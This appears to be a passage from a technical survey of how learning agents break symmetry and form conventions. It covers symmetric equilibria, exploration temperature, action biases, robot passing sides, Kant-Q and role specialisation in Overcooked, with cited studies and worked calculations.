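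A plan is symmetric if interchangeable players use the same policy. It is a local optimum among symmetric plans if the team can't do better through a small change that keeps it symmetric. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. So even if a search compares only nearby symmetric plans, once it reaches a local optimum, no player can gain by changing their own policy alone, however large the change.

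The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the plan is a local optimum, but one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action. Let every interchangeable player take that action with a small extra probability ε. The chance that exactly one of them switches is proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to ε² or less. When ε is small enough, the average gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches. This small symmetric change therefore improves the team's payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the plan is a local optimum.

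The converse is false. If both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis, the taxis face a matching game. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst symmetric plan.

The theorem means that a designer can't improve a shared policy at a local optimum by training one copy alone; at least two copies have to change. If Auto raises its chance of driving to work from 0.5 to 0.6 while Mobile stays at 0.5, the team still earns 1.5. If Mobile also lowers its chance to 0.4, the team earns 1.52.

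The guarantee weakens gradually when its assumptions hold only roughly. If each payoff is off by at most ε, a player can gain at most 2ε by switching. However, the proof requires that agents can move a little probability onto any single action. Some common policies for continuous actions can't do this, such as those that draw a steering angle from a bell curve.

A local optimum among symmetric plans may no longer be one if players can change their plans in different ways. Emmons and colleagues prove that in non-degenerate games it remains one exactly when nobody randomises. In the taxi game everybody randomises, and small opposite changes by Auto and Mobile improve the result.

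A player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions involved, so they can play one of them slightly more often without lowering their payoff, and this shift may give a partner a reason to shift too. If instead each player strictly prefers a single action, shifting away from it causes a loss proportional to the size of the shift. Any gain from two players shifting together is proportional to the square of that size, so for small shifts the loss is larger.

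"Non-degenerate" excludes games in which this reasoning fails. In one such game, two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. The team earns 1 if either plays *a*, slightly more than 1 if one plays *b* and the other *c*, and −10 if both play *b* or both play *c*. The best symmetric plan is for both to play *a* without randomising, yet neither player loses anything by switching while the other keeps playing *a*. If one player shifts a little probability to *b* and the other shifts a little to *c*, the team gains.

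Trying to break symmetry isn't always worthwhile. In another example, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and 0 otherwise. Robots that share a policy and aim for the higher reward do best by choosing *b* one time in ten and *c* otherwise, but they get the right combination only 39% of the time. Always choosing *a* is therefore the better shared policy unless ε is greater than about 1.6. It is also stable, because the reward drops to 0 if a single robot switches to another action.

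Designers can also share policies among only some of the agents. Emmons and colleagues imagine four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two next to it. The team earns 2 for each corner where guests can get both food and drink, 1 where they can get only drink, and 0 where they can't get drink. If all four butlers share a policy, they do best by each holding drink with probability 0.59, which earns an average of 1.66 per corner. With two policies, each shared by a pair of opposite butlers, one pair can hold food and the other drink, so every corner earns 2.

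### How often symmetric teams end up randomising

To find out how common such coin-tossing is, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games for testing algorithms. They drew 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and searched each game 20 times for the best symmetric plan. Half of the searches used a standard optimisation routine and the rest used the replicator dynamics.

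With random payoffs, the best plan involved randomising in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on their size. It never did in games where the highest payoffs require everyone to choose the same action. The 36% was for the smallest random games, which have two players and two actions. In these games, randomising is best exactly when acting differently has the highest of three independently drawn payoffs, so the expected share is one third.

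These percentages describe the best plan found in 20 searches. A single run of the replicator dynamics found that plan between 24% and 93% of the time, so a typical learner may well have settled on a different one. Random payoffs are also a poor guide to how often real tasks reward agents for acting differently.

An unstable coin toss doesn't always lead to useful roles. If a very slight change in payoffs makes driving home marginally better for each taxi, and both switch to it at once, the reward falls from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues simulated such sudden switches in the random games where the best plan involved randomising. They used the most harmful tiny change in payoffs, and the teams lost 56% to 90% of their reward on average. Gradual learners in the XOR game are safer because, when both lean towards the same action, that lean shrinks before it can do much damage.

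A central planner can find an equilibrium by picking the highest entry in the payoff table. Finding one that respects the game's symmetry is harder. This problem is "CLS-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem in a class that captures what gradient descent can solve. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* proves this for teams of five, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) for two players. Barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, no general method for this problem is much faster than gradient descent.

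### Exploration and the critical temperature

Learners also need to explore, and too much exploration prevents a convention from forming. Research on this goes back to Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They had pairs of agents play a matching game with payoffs of 10 and 0, using Q-learning, a value-based method. Each agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the reward for each action and, after every round, moves the estimate for the action it took a little closer to the reward it received. It then chooses action *i* with a probability proportional to

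e^(*Q*ᵢ/*T*).

This rule is called softmax or Boltzmann exploration, and *T* is the temperature. The agent chooses almost at random when the temperature is high, and nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate when it is low.

Claus and Boutilier lowered the temperature during training. The agents coordinated quickly, and each of the two conventions emerged in about half of the 100 trials. Agents that observed each other's actions and kept a separate estimate for every combination did only slightly better. If the agents had explored at random throughout, each agent's estimates for its two actions would have stayed close to 5. Each agent would still have had a slight preference by chance, but nothing would have made the two agents' preferences match.

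A third game added a penalty for mismatching the two best actions, along with a safe alternative that gave a smaller reward. When the penalty was large, early random play made the best actions look bad, and the agents almost always settled on the safe one.

Somewhere between random play and no exploration, a convention becomes possible. For the XOR game with payoffs of 1 and 0, suppose B calls with probability ½ + *y*. Calling then earns A ½ − *y* on average and waiting earns ½ + *y*, so calling is worse by 2*y*. Near one half, the softmax rule turns a difference *d* between two estimates into a change in probability of *d*/(4*T*). Once A's estimates have caught up, A therefore calls with probability

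½ − *y*/(2*T*).

If *T* is above ½, A's response is smaller than the lean that caused it, B's response to A is smaller still, and both return to choosing at random with equal odds. If *T* is below ½, each response is larger than the last, and the callers move into opposite roles. In the matching game, each agent leans the same way as its partner instead of the opposite way, but the size of the response is unchanged, so the critical temperature is again ½. The critical temperature scales with the payoffs, so it is 5 in Claus and Boutilier's game.

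Below the critical temperature, the coin toss is still a resting point but an unstable one, with a stable convention on either side of it. In each convention the gap *D* between the callers' probabilities satisfies *D* = tanh(*D*/(2*T*)), which gives these values:

| Temperature | Chance that each caller plays its role | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
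| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, analyze the general case and show that two such learners always settle down if both keep exploring, so the pair can't cycle between conventions forever. Their stability condition reproduces the threshold of ½ and extends it to agents that explore at different rates. In the two small games, a convention can form if the product of the agents' temperatures is below ¼. For example, an agent with a temperature of 1 can form a convention with a partner at 0.2, but not with one at 0.3.

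Their analysis also shows that when two conventions are equally good, as in both small games, the coin toss splits smoothly into two branches as the temperature falls past the critical point, and neither branch has an advantage. In most coordination games with unequal payoffs, only the risk-dominant convention connects smoothly to the high-temperature state. In a game that treats both players alike, this convention is the better choice against a partner who tosses a coin. The other convention appears separately at a lower temperature, so a pair that starts at a high temperature and cools slowly will not normally reach it.

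Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, explain the split through a single quantity. In a common-payoff game where all agents explore at the same rate, a continuous form of Q-learning always increases

expected reward + *T* × (the sum of the agents' entropies),

where entropy measures how random a policy is. Near the coin toss, a gap of *D* in the XOR game adds ½*D*² to the reward and takes about *D*² off the total entropy. The sum therefore changes by (½ − *T*)*D*², which is a gain only when *T* is below ½. Forkel and colleagues prove a related result for longer tasks, where a strong enough reward for randomness prevents symmetry breaking.

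Exploration can also undo a convention. If the temperature for a pair of callers rises past the critical value and then falls again, their roles may end up reversed. Leonardos and Piliouras show that the change can last in a stag hunt, where two players can earn 3 each by taking a risk together or 1.5 each by playing safe. A temporary burst of exploration moved the players from the better outcome to the safe one, and they stayed there after exploration stopped. In games of this kind, enough exploration by just one player has the same effect.

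Critical exploration rates also exist in much larger games. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) studies games with many actions and random payoffs. The players' starting points affect the result below the critical rate but not above it. The critical rate rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. For many players with identical payoffs, it is roughly twice as high as in games of pure conflict.

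### A test on a crowded grid

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) looks for similar transitions in a task that takes many steps. Agents move around a square grid with one goal. An agent loses 0.005 reward for each step and gains 1 for reaching the goal. The team succeeds only if every agent reaches it. The grids were 8 to 32 cells wide and held 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi trained 50 teams for each of 19 combinations of grid size and crowding.

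Yamaguchi's learners all use the same network and the same store of past experience, though Yamaguchi calls them independent. Each agent also observes its own identification number.

The results fall into three phases. In small and sparsely filled grids, teams succeeded often and learned steadily. In large or crowded grids, success fell almost to zero. In the fragile region between them, agents repeatedly began to arrive together and then lost that coordination. Yamaguchi measured stability by how much the errors in the network's reward predictions varied, and set the thresholds for success and stability at the 60th percentile of the results. Percentile thresholds always put some combinations on each side, so they alone are not evidence of a sharp transition.

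Yamaguchi then removed the identification numbers and trained 25 teams per combination on the two smaller grid sizes. Success no longer varied with crowding, and neither the coordinated nor the fragile phase appeared. The network's updates also became several times larger. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents produce the phases by causing "kernel drift", a change in how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions as the other agents learn.

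The comparison is good evidence that identification numbers help a shared network coordinate in this task. The explanation based on drift is weaker. Yamaguchi argues that without the numbers, drift disappears because every agent's surroundings match the team average. But that average still changes whenever the shared network learns something new, even if every agent's surroundings match it at every moment.

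The task is also an imperfect test of symmetry breaking, because the rewards don't require agents to take different roles and the measurements record when agents arrive but not whether each has settled into a distinct role. The rule for ending an episode may account for some of the failures in crowded grids. An episode stops once the team's total reward reaches 80% of the number of agents, which in a large team can happen before the last agents arrive.

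A more direct test would be to give each agent its own network and vary the initial difference between the networks. If the gradient equations also apply to such a task, each tenfold reduction in that difference should delay the division of roles by the same amount of training.

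## How low-level action biases select a convention

Since learning enlarges small differences, a slight tilt towards one action early in training can determine which convention forms. Such a tilt is a low-level action bias if it doesn't come from strategic learning about the partner. The term covers several distinct things:

- Starting weights can make an untrained network favour one action by chance.
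- Exploration noise can try some actions more often than others. If a robot has two ways to steer right and one way to steer left, random exploration takes it right two thirds of the time.
- Motor reflexes are built-in responses, such as turning away from a nearby object.
- The order of actions matters when a program rates two of them equally and takes the first on its list.
- Small reward terms can favour one action, for example through a penalty for passing on the left.

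Starting weights act once, at the start of training, while a reward term acts throughout. Some biases, such as the order of actions in a shared program, are the same in every agent. Others, such as an agent's own random weights, are specific to one agent.

### How large a bias has to be

In the matching game, suppose that each driver starts by going left with probability

½ + *b* + noise,

where *b* is a bias that both drivers share. The noise is drawn separately for each driver from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Under the gradient equations for this game, both drivers end up on the left if their two starting probabilities add up to more than 1. The sum exceeds 1 by 2*b* plus the two noise terms, which together have a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. The pair therefore settles on the left with probability

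Φ(2*b*/(√2 × *s*)) = Φ(√2 × *b*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

| Common bias | Chance that a pair settles on the left | Chance that two separately trained pairs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| *s*/10 | 0.556 | 0.506 |
| *s*/4 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| *s*/2 | 0.760 | 0.635 |
| *s* | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| 2*s* | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The outcome depends only on the ratio of bias to noise. A bias of one percentage point has little effect if the noise is ten points, but it determines almost every outcome if the noise is half a point. Agreement between separately trained pairs rises more slowly than the share of pairs that settle on the favored convention. When the bias is half as large as the noise, three quarters of pairs settle on left, yet two pairs still disagree more than a third of the time.

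Luck in the early rounds of training has the same effect as a larger *s*, because it pushes different pairs in different directions. Parameter sharing also weakens the effect of a common bias. When two drivers have separate networks, their noise partly averages out, but two copies of one network have the same noise, so the probability falls to Φ(*b*/*s*), which is 0.69 for a bias of *s*/2 and 0.84 for a bias of *s*.

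Larger groups average out more noise. If *n* drivers with separate networks all meet each other equally often, the probability that they settle on the left becomes Φ(√*n* × *b*/*s*). With a bias of *s*/2, ten drivers settle on the left 94% of the time. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) proves a related result for players linked in a network. If their starting preferences are small enough, the sign of one weighted sum of those preferences determines which action they all settle on.

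A small reward term can be treated in the same way. Suppose each driver gets a bonus *r* for going left, whatever the partner does. "Both right" is still an equilibrium as long as *r* is below 1, because a driver who switches alone gains *r* and loses 1. But the bonus adds 2*r* to the rate at which the shared lean, *p* + *q* − 1, changes:

d(*p* + *q* − 1)/d*t* = 2(*p* + *q* − 1) + 2*r*

The pair now ends up on the left if its starting lean is above −*r*, so the bonus works like a starting bias of *r*/2 in each driver. With noise of 0.01 and no other bias, a bonus worth 1% of the reward for passing sends 76% of pairs to the left, and a bonus worth 2% sends 92%.

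### Why a common bias cannot assign roles

In the XOR game, the outcome depends on the difference between the callers' starting probabilities. Both probabilities include the common bias *b*, which cancels out, so each caller is equally likely to become the one who calls back, however large *b* is. A bonus that both callers receive for calling back also cancels out.

Only a difference between the agents can favour one assignment of roles. If caller A's bias exceeds caller B's by *d*, the probability that A becomes the one who calls is Φ(*d*/(√2 × *s*)), which is 0.76 when *d* = *s* and 0.92 when *d* = 2*s*.

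A shared bias is harmful at first. Leaving noise aside, two callers who share a bias *b* earn ½ − 2*b*² on average, so a bias of 0.2 lowers their average reward from 0.5 to 0.42. Learning then removes the shared bias, but agents that don't learn together keep it. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents based on the same language model had to divide up targets or kitchen tasks. With ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, they chose the same target or went to the same cooking station.

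Whether agents share a bias depends on how one describes their actions. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, one heading north and the other south. If their actions are described as east and west, they face an XOR game, because they pass only if one takes the east side and the other the west. If the actions are described as left and right, they face a matching game, because they pass if both keep right or both keep left. A shared tendency to turn right lets them pass, while a shared tendency to turn east makes them collide. Lewis makes this point about redescribing actions, and the robots can use the redescription here because they can tell their own left from right.

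### Passing sides in robot navigation

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) provides an early example of such a tendency. Two simulated robots try to reach their goals quickly without colliding. Each robot sees the other's position, velocity and size, but not the other's goal. Both use the same network, which estimates how long a robot will take to reach its goal from a given situation. Each robot chooses its next velocity based on these estimates.

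When two identical robots had to swap places, they passed each other on the right, although no rule or reward specified a side. They still did so after a small shift in their starting positions, but after a larger shift they passed on the left, which gave them a shorter and smoother path. Two robots of different sizes and preferred speeds passed on the left even in a symmetric encounter.

The preferred side can flip because the network's input combines position, velocity, size and goal, so it may be the right in one kind of encounter and the left in another. Two identical robots in a symmetric encounter choose the same side because the network receives the same input for each and produces the same output.

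Chen and colleagues attribute the robots' choice of side largely to the network's starting weights and the random encounters in training. They inferred this without retraining the network with other starting weights or encounters to see how often each side emerged.

The researchers measured how strong the preferences were. Under right-handed traffic rules, robots pass oncoming traffic on the right and overtake on the left. The table shows how often pairs of robots followed these rules in 200 random encounters. The researchers included a mirror image of each encounter so that the tests favoured neither side.

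| Method | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric rule, no learning | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| Network trained with two robots | 63% | 62% | 57% |
| Network trained with up to four robots | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Same, with a penalty for right-handed behaviour | 2% | 15% | 14% |
| Same, with a penalty for left-handed behaviour | 98% | 85% | 83% |

The network trained with up to four robots mixed human rules, since it usually passed on the right but also overtook on the right. A steering bias shared by the robots would explain this mixture only if the bias varied with the situation.

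For the last two rows, Chen and colleagues added a small penalty whenever another robot was in a zone on the wrong side. To teach robots to pass on the right, for example, they penalised a robot if an oncoming robot was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. Mirroring the zones produced the left-handed rules.

With full-size zones, a network for two robots learned to choose the intended side in all validation cases within 700 episodes. With zones 30% smaller, it needed 1,250 episodes. Larger zones could make training unstable, but as long as training converged, zone size had little effect on the final behaviour. The researchers trained a left-handed and a right-handed policy from the same starting weights, so the penalty must have caused the difference between them. The robots still broke the rules when following them meant too long a detour, and in the two-robot tests their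 average delay rose only from 0.27 seconds to about 0.30.

A second change to training helped the penalty work. A robot's path can be hundreds of steps long, and random changes to single steps rarely move it to the other side of an oncoming robot. The researchers therefore reflected some of the recorded paths, so that the network also learned from encounters on the opposite side. Without this step, robots could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. In the matching game, a small bonus easily shifts the outcome because both drivers keep trying both actions, but a robot that almost never tries the other side gets little information about the penalty it would avoid there.

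Robots also develop such preferences without being given a rule. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, trained four-legged robots to navigate using only a forward-facing depth camera and knowledge of their own goals. One policy controlled up to 512 robots in simulation and six real ones. When two groups met, such as on a narrow bridge, the robots consistently gave way to the right, although the training objective did not reward them for coordinating their turns.

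Zhang and colleagues suggest that this pattern reduces collisions and helps the robots make progress in crowds. That could explain why the robots follow some rule, but not why they chose right over left, since giving way to the left would reduce collisions just as well. Possible causes include the starting weights, the layout of the training scenes or a slight asymmetry in the simulated robot.

### Errors and luck during training

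Even when agents start without a preference, errors in their estimates of future reward can create one. Many policy-gradient methods train a second network, the critic, to make these estimates, which makes the updates less noisy. If the critic overrates one of two equivalent actions, it pushes the policy towards that action. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* tests this by varying how heavily the updates rely on the critic. Heavy reliance opened a gap between self-play and cross-play, as one would expect if separate runs had broken the symmetry differently. The evidence is limited, with only four runs per setting. It shows that critic errors can lead to arbitrary conventions, but not which convention a given error produces.

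Luck in exploration has a similar effect on roles. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes two agents that must reach opposite sides without colliding. Although their positions were symmetric, one learned to go straight and the other learned to step aside. The paper attributes the roles to which agent happened to find its reward first. This would fit the XOR calculation, in which any early difference between the agents grows. Testing the explanation would require giving a chosen agent the first reward and checking whether it learns to go straight.

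Language models' biases come from their earlier training rather than from random starting weights. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that both the models' individual biases and biases that arise from interactions between them steer groups towards particular conventions.

### When nothing settles a tie

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) analyses a learning method in which how an agent chooses between equally rated actions can matter a great deal. For each situation, each agent keeps one estimate per action of how well things would go if all agents took that action. After each step, the agent receives its own reward and one extra bit showing whether all agents took the same action. It updates its estimate only if they did. Apart from occasional exploration, it takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks exact ties by choosing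 the first action on the list.

Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all agents' estimates converge to the same values. If one common action is best in every situation, all agents also settle on it after a finite time. This isn't guaranteed if two are exactly tied for best, because the agents' estimates can keep changing order and the order can differ between agents. Play "can miscoordinate indefinitely" even though the estimates converge. They derive this from the theory and do not test it experimentally.

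The matching game has this kind of tie, since "both left" and "both right" are each worth 1. Suppose each driver measures its rewards with a small random error. After many rounds, driver A may rate left at 1.001 and right at 0.999, while driver B has the reverse. Both know the values almost perfectly, but A goes left and B goes right, so they collide. If their errors are independent, their rankings disagree half the time.

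Ordinary Q-learners would lower their estimates after each collision, and eventually one driver would switch. A Kant-Q driver learns nothing from a collision, because its estimates cover only rounds in which both drivers do the same thing. Its preference for left or right can change only after a round in which exploration leads both drivers to choose the same side. More accurate learning doesn't help, because the two options are equally good.

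Choosing the first action on the list solves the problem if both estimates are exactly equal. This happens in the one-move matching game when rewards are error-free and the future has no weight, because each estimate's first update replaces its starting value with the reward, so both become exactly 1. Both drivers then take the first action, and so would drivers from any other training run with the same list. But even a tiny error makes the estimates unequal, and the rule no longer applies. A designer could extend the rule by treating estimates as equal if they differ by less than some margin, which would amount to giving every agent the same convention in advance.

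The order of actions can't help in the XOR game, where both callers would take the first action. Kant-Q is unsuitable for that game anyway, because the callers earn 0 whenever they take the same action.

The Kant-Q experiments test another low-level feature, whether agents explore together. In a simulated fishery, agents share a lake and each month choose one of eight catch sizes. They need to find a size that everyone can take without emptying the lake. If five agents each explored separately half the time, an action that none of them currently preferred would be updated only about once in a million visits, because all five would have to try it at once.

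Agents that instead used the same random seed always explored the same action together. The table shows how they performed over a simulated year after training.

| Agents | Exploration | Months before the lake ran out | Catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | separate | 5.4 | 50 |
| 5 | shared | 12, the full year | 120 |
| 200 | separate | 1.0 | 20 |
| 200 | shared | 12, the full year | 120 |

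The results are averages over five training runs. Shared exploration helped the agents find the best common action. It would not break a tie between two equally good actions, because it gives the agents the same experiences but not the same measurement errors. It also requires them to agree on a seed beforehand, which is a form of explicit coordination.

Starting values can persist in Kant-Q when a partner never tries an action. If the partner always goes right, a Kant-Q driver never learns what "both left" is worth. If its random starting value for "both left" is higher than the true value of "both right", it will keep going left and colliding, apart from occasional exploration.

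### Reflexes under a learning system

Motor reflexes differ from the other biases because they act during an encounter, before the players have committed to a choice. Research on their role builds on an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, in which 568 people recruited online played the Battle of the Exes in pairs. Each player moved a marker on a screen towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent. The other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 in the high-stakes version. If both players were too close to the same target when one reached it, neither earned anything. The targets swapped places at random between rounds.

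In half of the pairs, players chose a target in secret and could not change course. In the other half, they could turn at any time. Each pair played 50 or 60 rounds, and the researchers measured three things:

- Efficiency is the pair's total earnings as a share of the most they could have earned.
- Fairness compares how often each player got the better target. It is 1 if they got it equally often and 0 if one player always did.
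- Surprisal measures how hard it is to predict one round from the one before. A lower value means a more stable pattern.

| Condition | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, low stakes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| One choice, high stakes | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Real time, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real time, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Real-time play helped people avoid each other, but its effect on conventions depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, players could sort out each round as it happened and behaved less predictably than players who chose only once, but when the stakes were high, they behaved more predictably. High-stakes pairs also began with longer conflicts, in which both headed for the better target before one gave way, but ended with shorter ones. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that high-stakes conflicts push people to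 form a convention, such as taking turns or each always going to the same location, and that there is less need for one when conflicts are easy to resolve.

Freire and colleagues built simulated robots to reproduce these results. Each robot has two layers of control. The lower layer consists of reflexes that connect sensors directly to wheels, steering the robot towards rewards and away from the other robot. For example, when the left sensor detects the other robot more strongly, the left wheel speeds up and the right wheel slows down, so the robot turns right, away from the other.

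The upper layer is a reinforcement learner that acts once per round. Its only input is whether the robot got the high reward, the low reward or a tie in the previous round. It chooses one of three actions: "go to the high reward" switches off the reflex that attracts the robot to the low reward, "go to the low reward" switches off the reflex that attracts it to the high reward, and "none" leaves all reflexes active.

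Freire and colleagues switched off one layer at a time to find out what each contributes, testing 50 pairs of robots per condition. Each cell in the table gives the result for high stakes, then for low stakes.

| Active layers | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 1.09 / 1.17 |
| Reflexes only | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 1.17 / 1.25 |
| Learning only | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 1.16 / 1.18 |

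Neither layer alone did much better than tossing a coin, which would give an efficiency of 0.5. Together they avoided most ties and, when the stakes were high, produced the most stable behaviour. When the stakes were low, the difference between the full system and learning alone was negligible. The high fairness of robots with only reflexes is less meaningful than it seems, because so many of their rounds ended in ties that there were few rewards to share.

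This intervention removes the whole reflex layer at once, so the robots also lost the ability to change course during a round. Their scores match the full model's scores in the one-choice condition. Some of the benefit may therefore come from real-time control in general rather than from these particular reflexes.

The reflexes also can't by themselves favour one convention over another. They treat left and right alike and are identical in both robots, so they cancel out just as a common bias does in the XOR game. They let small differences in position determine which robot gives way in a round. Freire and colleagues suggest that such early successes help the learner form a convention sooner. Some pairs of robots learned to take turns, while in others one robot always got the better reward. Reflexes could select between these outcomes only if they differed between the robots, for instance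 if one robot had a stronger tendency to turn away.

The researchers chose the learner's settings to fit the human data, which partly explains the good match with people in the real-time conditions. Without reflexes, the robots were much less efficient than people who could choose only once, and all versions were less predictable than people. The model also made the new prediction that as the larger reward rises from 1 to 32 times the smaller one, the robots rely more on the learner and less on the reflexes alone.

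### Removing a bias after training

Few experiments seem to have set a starting or motor bias directly, trained many groups of agents and counted the resulting conventions. The closest test is in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, where Zhang and Zhao (2026) removed a bias after the agents had learned it.

The simulation had 640 agents on a ring of 64 places. 448 agents produced a resource, giving up some reward to do so, and the other 192 only consumed it. All agents benefited from the resource and lost reward in crowded places. Each agent used its own table of estimates to learn whether to stay, move left or move right. All estimates started equal, and agents broke ties at random, so neither the starting values nor the order of actions favoured a direction.

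A shared direction still formed in some conditions. When producers learned four times faster than consumers, the agents gathered in bands that travelled around the ring in all ten training runs at both pairs of learning rates tested. Across all the runs with travelling bands, 96% of producers and 86% of consumers moved more often in the band's direction than against it. Producers did so even when they observed the same thing on both sides. The direction varied between runs. In one of the two conditions, the producers' bias had an average strength of 0.33, on a scale where 1 means always moving one way, but the average was only 0.04 when direction was taken into account, because left and right biases largely cancelled across runs.

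Zhang and Zhao then removed each agent's preference for left or right by averaging its policy with the policy's mirror image. The agent still tended to seek out resources but treated both directions alike.

| Policies | Condition 1: groups that travelled | Condition 1: clustering | Condition 2: groups that travelled | Condition 2: clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 49 of 50 | 14.8 | 50 of 50 | 22.6 |
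| Mirror-averaged | 0 of 50 | 7.3 | 2 of 50 | 20.9 |
| Extra random moves | 4 of 50 | 3.0 | 4 of 50 | 2.5 |

Random placement would give a clustering score of about 1. The last row controls for the extra randomness that averaging introduces. Random moves also stopped the travel, but they broke up the clusters almost completely, while mirror-averaging preserved many of them, especially in the second condition. This is good evidence that the shared preference for a direction kept the bands moving.

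It doesn't show what chose the direction, because the researchers changed the policies only after training. It is also unclear whether the shared direction is a convention in the sense used here, because the agents have partly conflicting interests and the researchers did not test whether an agent would lose by moving against the band. Moving together also didn't solve a problem for the group, since the agents in both conditions earned less in total than agents that moved at random.

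The directions were also less permanent than one would expect from the gradient equations for the matching game. When Zhang and Zhao extended training from 200 to 1,600 episodes, all five groups in one condition reversed direction once. In the other condition, the shared preference weakened and reversed repeatedly. A bias in the starting values might therefore determine which way such a group moves at first, but not later.

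## Roles and conventions in larger groups and tasks

In the XOR game, two players get no reward unless they act differently. Tasks with many steps are seldom so strict. Two cooks who share a kitchen can split the work, with one filling the pots while the other serves, or each can make whole soups alone. They have a reason to take on different roles only if splitting the work earns more reward than working separately.

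### When learners specialise

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, helps to estimate when it does. It gives the speed-up from running a job on several processors. If a share *f* of the job can run *s* times faster and the rest must run as before, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Two cooks who each make whole soups are like two processors, so *s* is 2. If they never get in each other's way, *f* is 1 and they work twice as fast as one cook. If half the work takes place at a stove that only one of them can use at a time, *f* is ½ and they work only 1.33 times as fast.

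A 2025 account of specialisation extends this idea to teams of learning agents. It estimates how much faster a team of generalists, who each do the whole task, would be than a single agent. The estimate depends on team size and on how many agents can do each part of the task at once. Agents should become generalists where the speed-up is large, and specialise where narrow passages or scarce equipment would keep generalists waiting for each other.

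Researchers tested this prediction in Overcooked, a game in which agents put onions or tomatoes in a pot, cook them, fetch a bowl and serve the soup. They built 3,200 kitchens by varying the floor plan, the workstations and the recipe. In each kitchen they trained a pair of independent agents five times and kept the run with the highest reward. They then measured how differently the two agents divided their effort among jobs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if both agents do the same mix of jobs and 1 if they have no job in common.

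Nearly half of the pairs specialised almost completely, with scores above 0.9, while 22% were almost pure generalists, with scores below 0.1. The averages mostly varied as predicted:

| Kitchen or recipe | Average specialisation |
|---|---|
| One pot | 0.77 |
| Two pots | 0.57 |
| Few bottlenecks | 0.61 |
| Some bottlenecks | 0.69 |
| Many bottlenecks | 0.86 |
| One ingredient | 0.54 |
| Two ingredients | 0.73 |
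| Three ingredients | 0.67 |

The total number of workstations made no significant difference. This is probably because a pot stays occupied while the soup cooks, whereas a cook needs an onion pile or a serving station only for a moment.

The account predicted specialisation in a particular kitchen only moderately well. The correlation between predicted speed-up and specialisation was −0.49. A statistical model that used the speed-up to classify pairs as specialists or generalists was right 74% of the time, but calling every pair specialists would have been right 75% of the time. The model found most of the generalists, but more than half of the pairs it labelled generalists were specialists.

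The account fit the results better in a second experiment, where every kitchen measured 5 × 5 squares. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 91%, although only 58% of pairs were specialists. The reported scores could have come from a test on as few as eleven cases, so the correlation is the more reliable result. In these kitchens, pairs with one pot had an average specialisation of 0.68 and a reward of 14.9, while pairs with two pots had 0.28 and 18.9.

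Kitchen size matters because agents do not always find the best arrangement. In a third experiment, the researchers enlarged a kitchen in which it was best, at every size, for both agents to be generalists. For three-onion soup, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the reward fell by half. The researchers suggest that agents settle for roles when exploration is hard, because an agent that does only part of the job has less to learn. The evidence for this is mixed, since when the agents could not enter the added space, their reward still fell but specialisation showed no steady trend.

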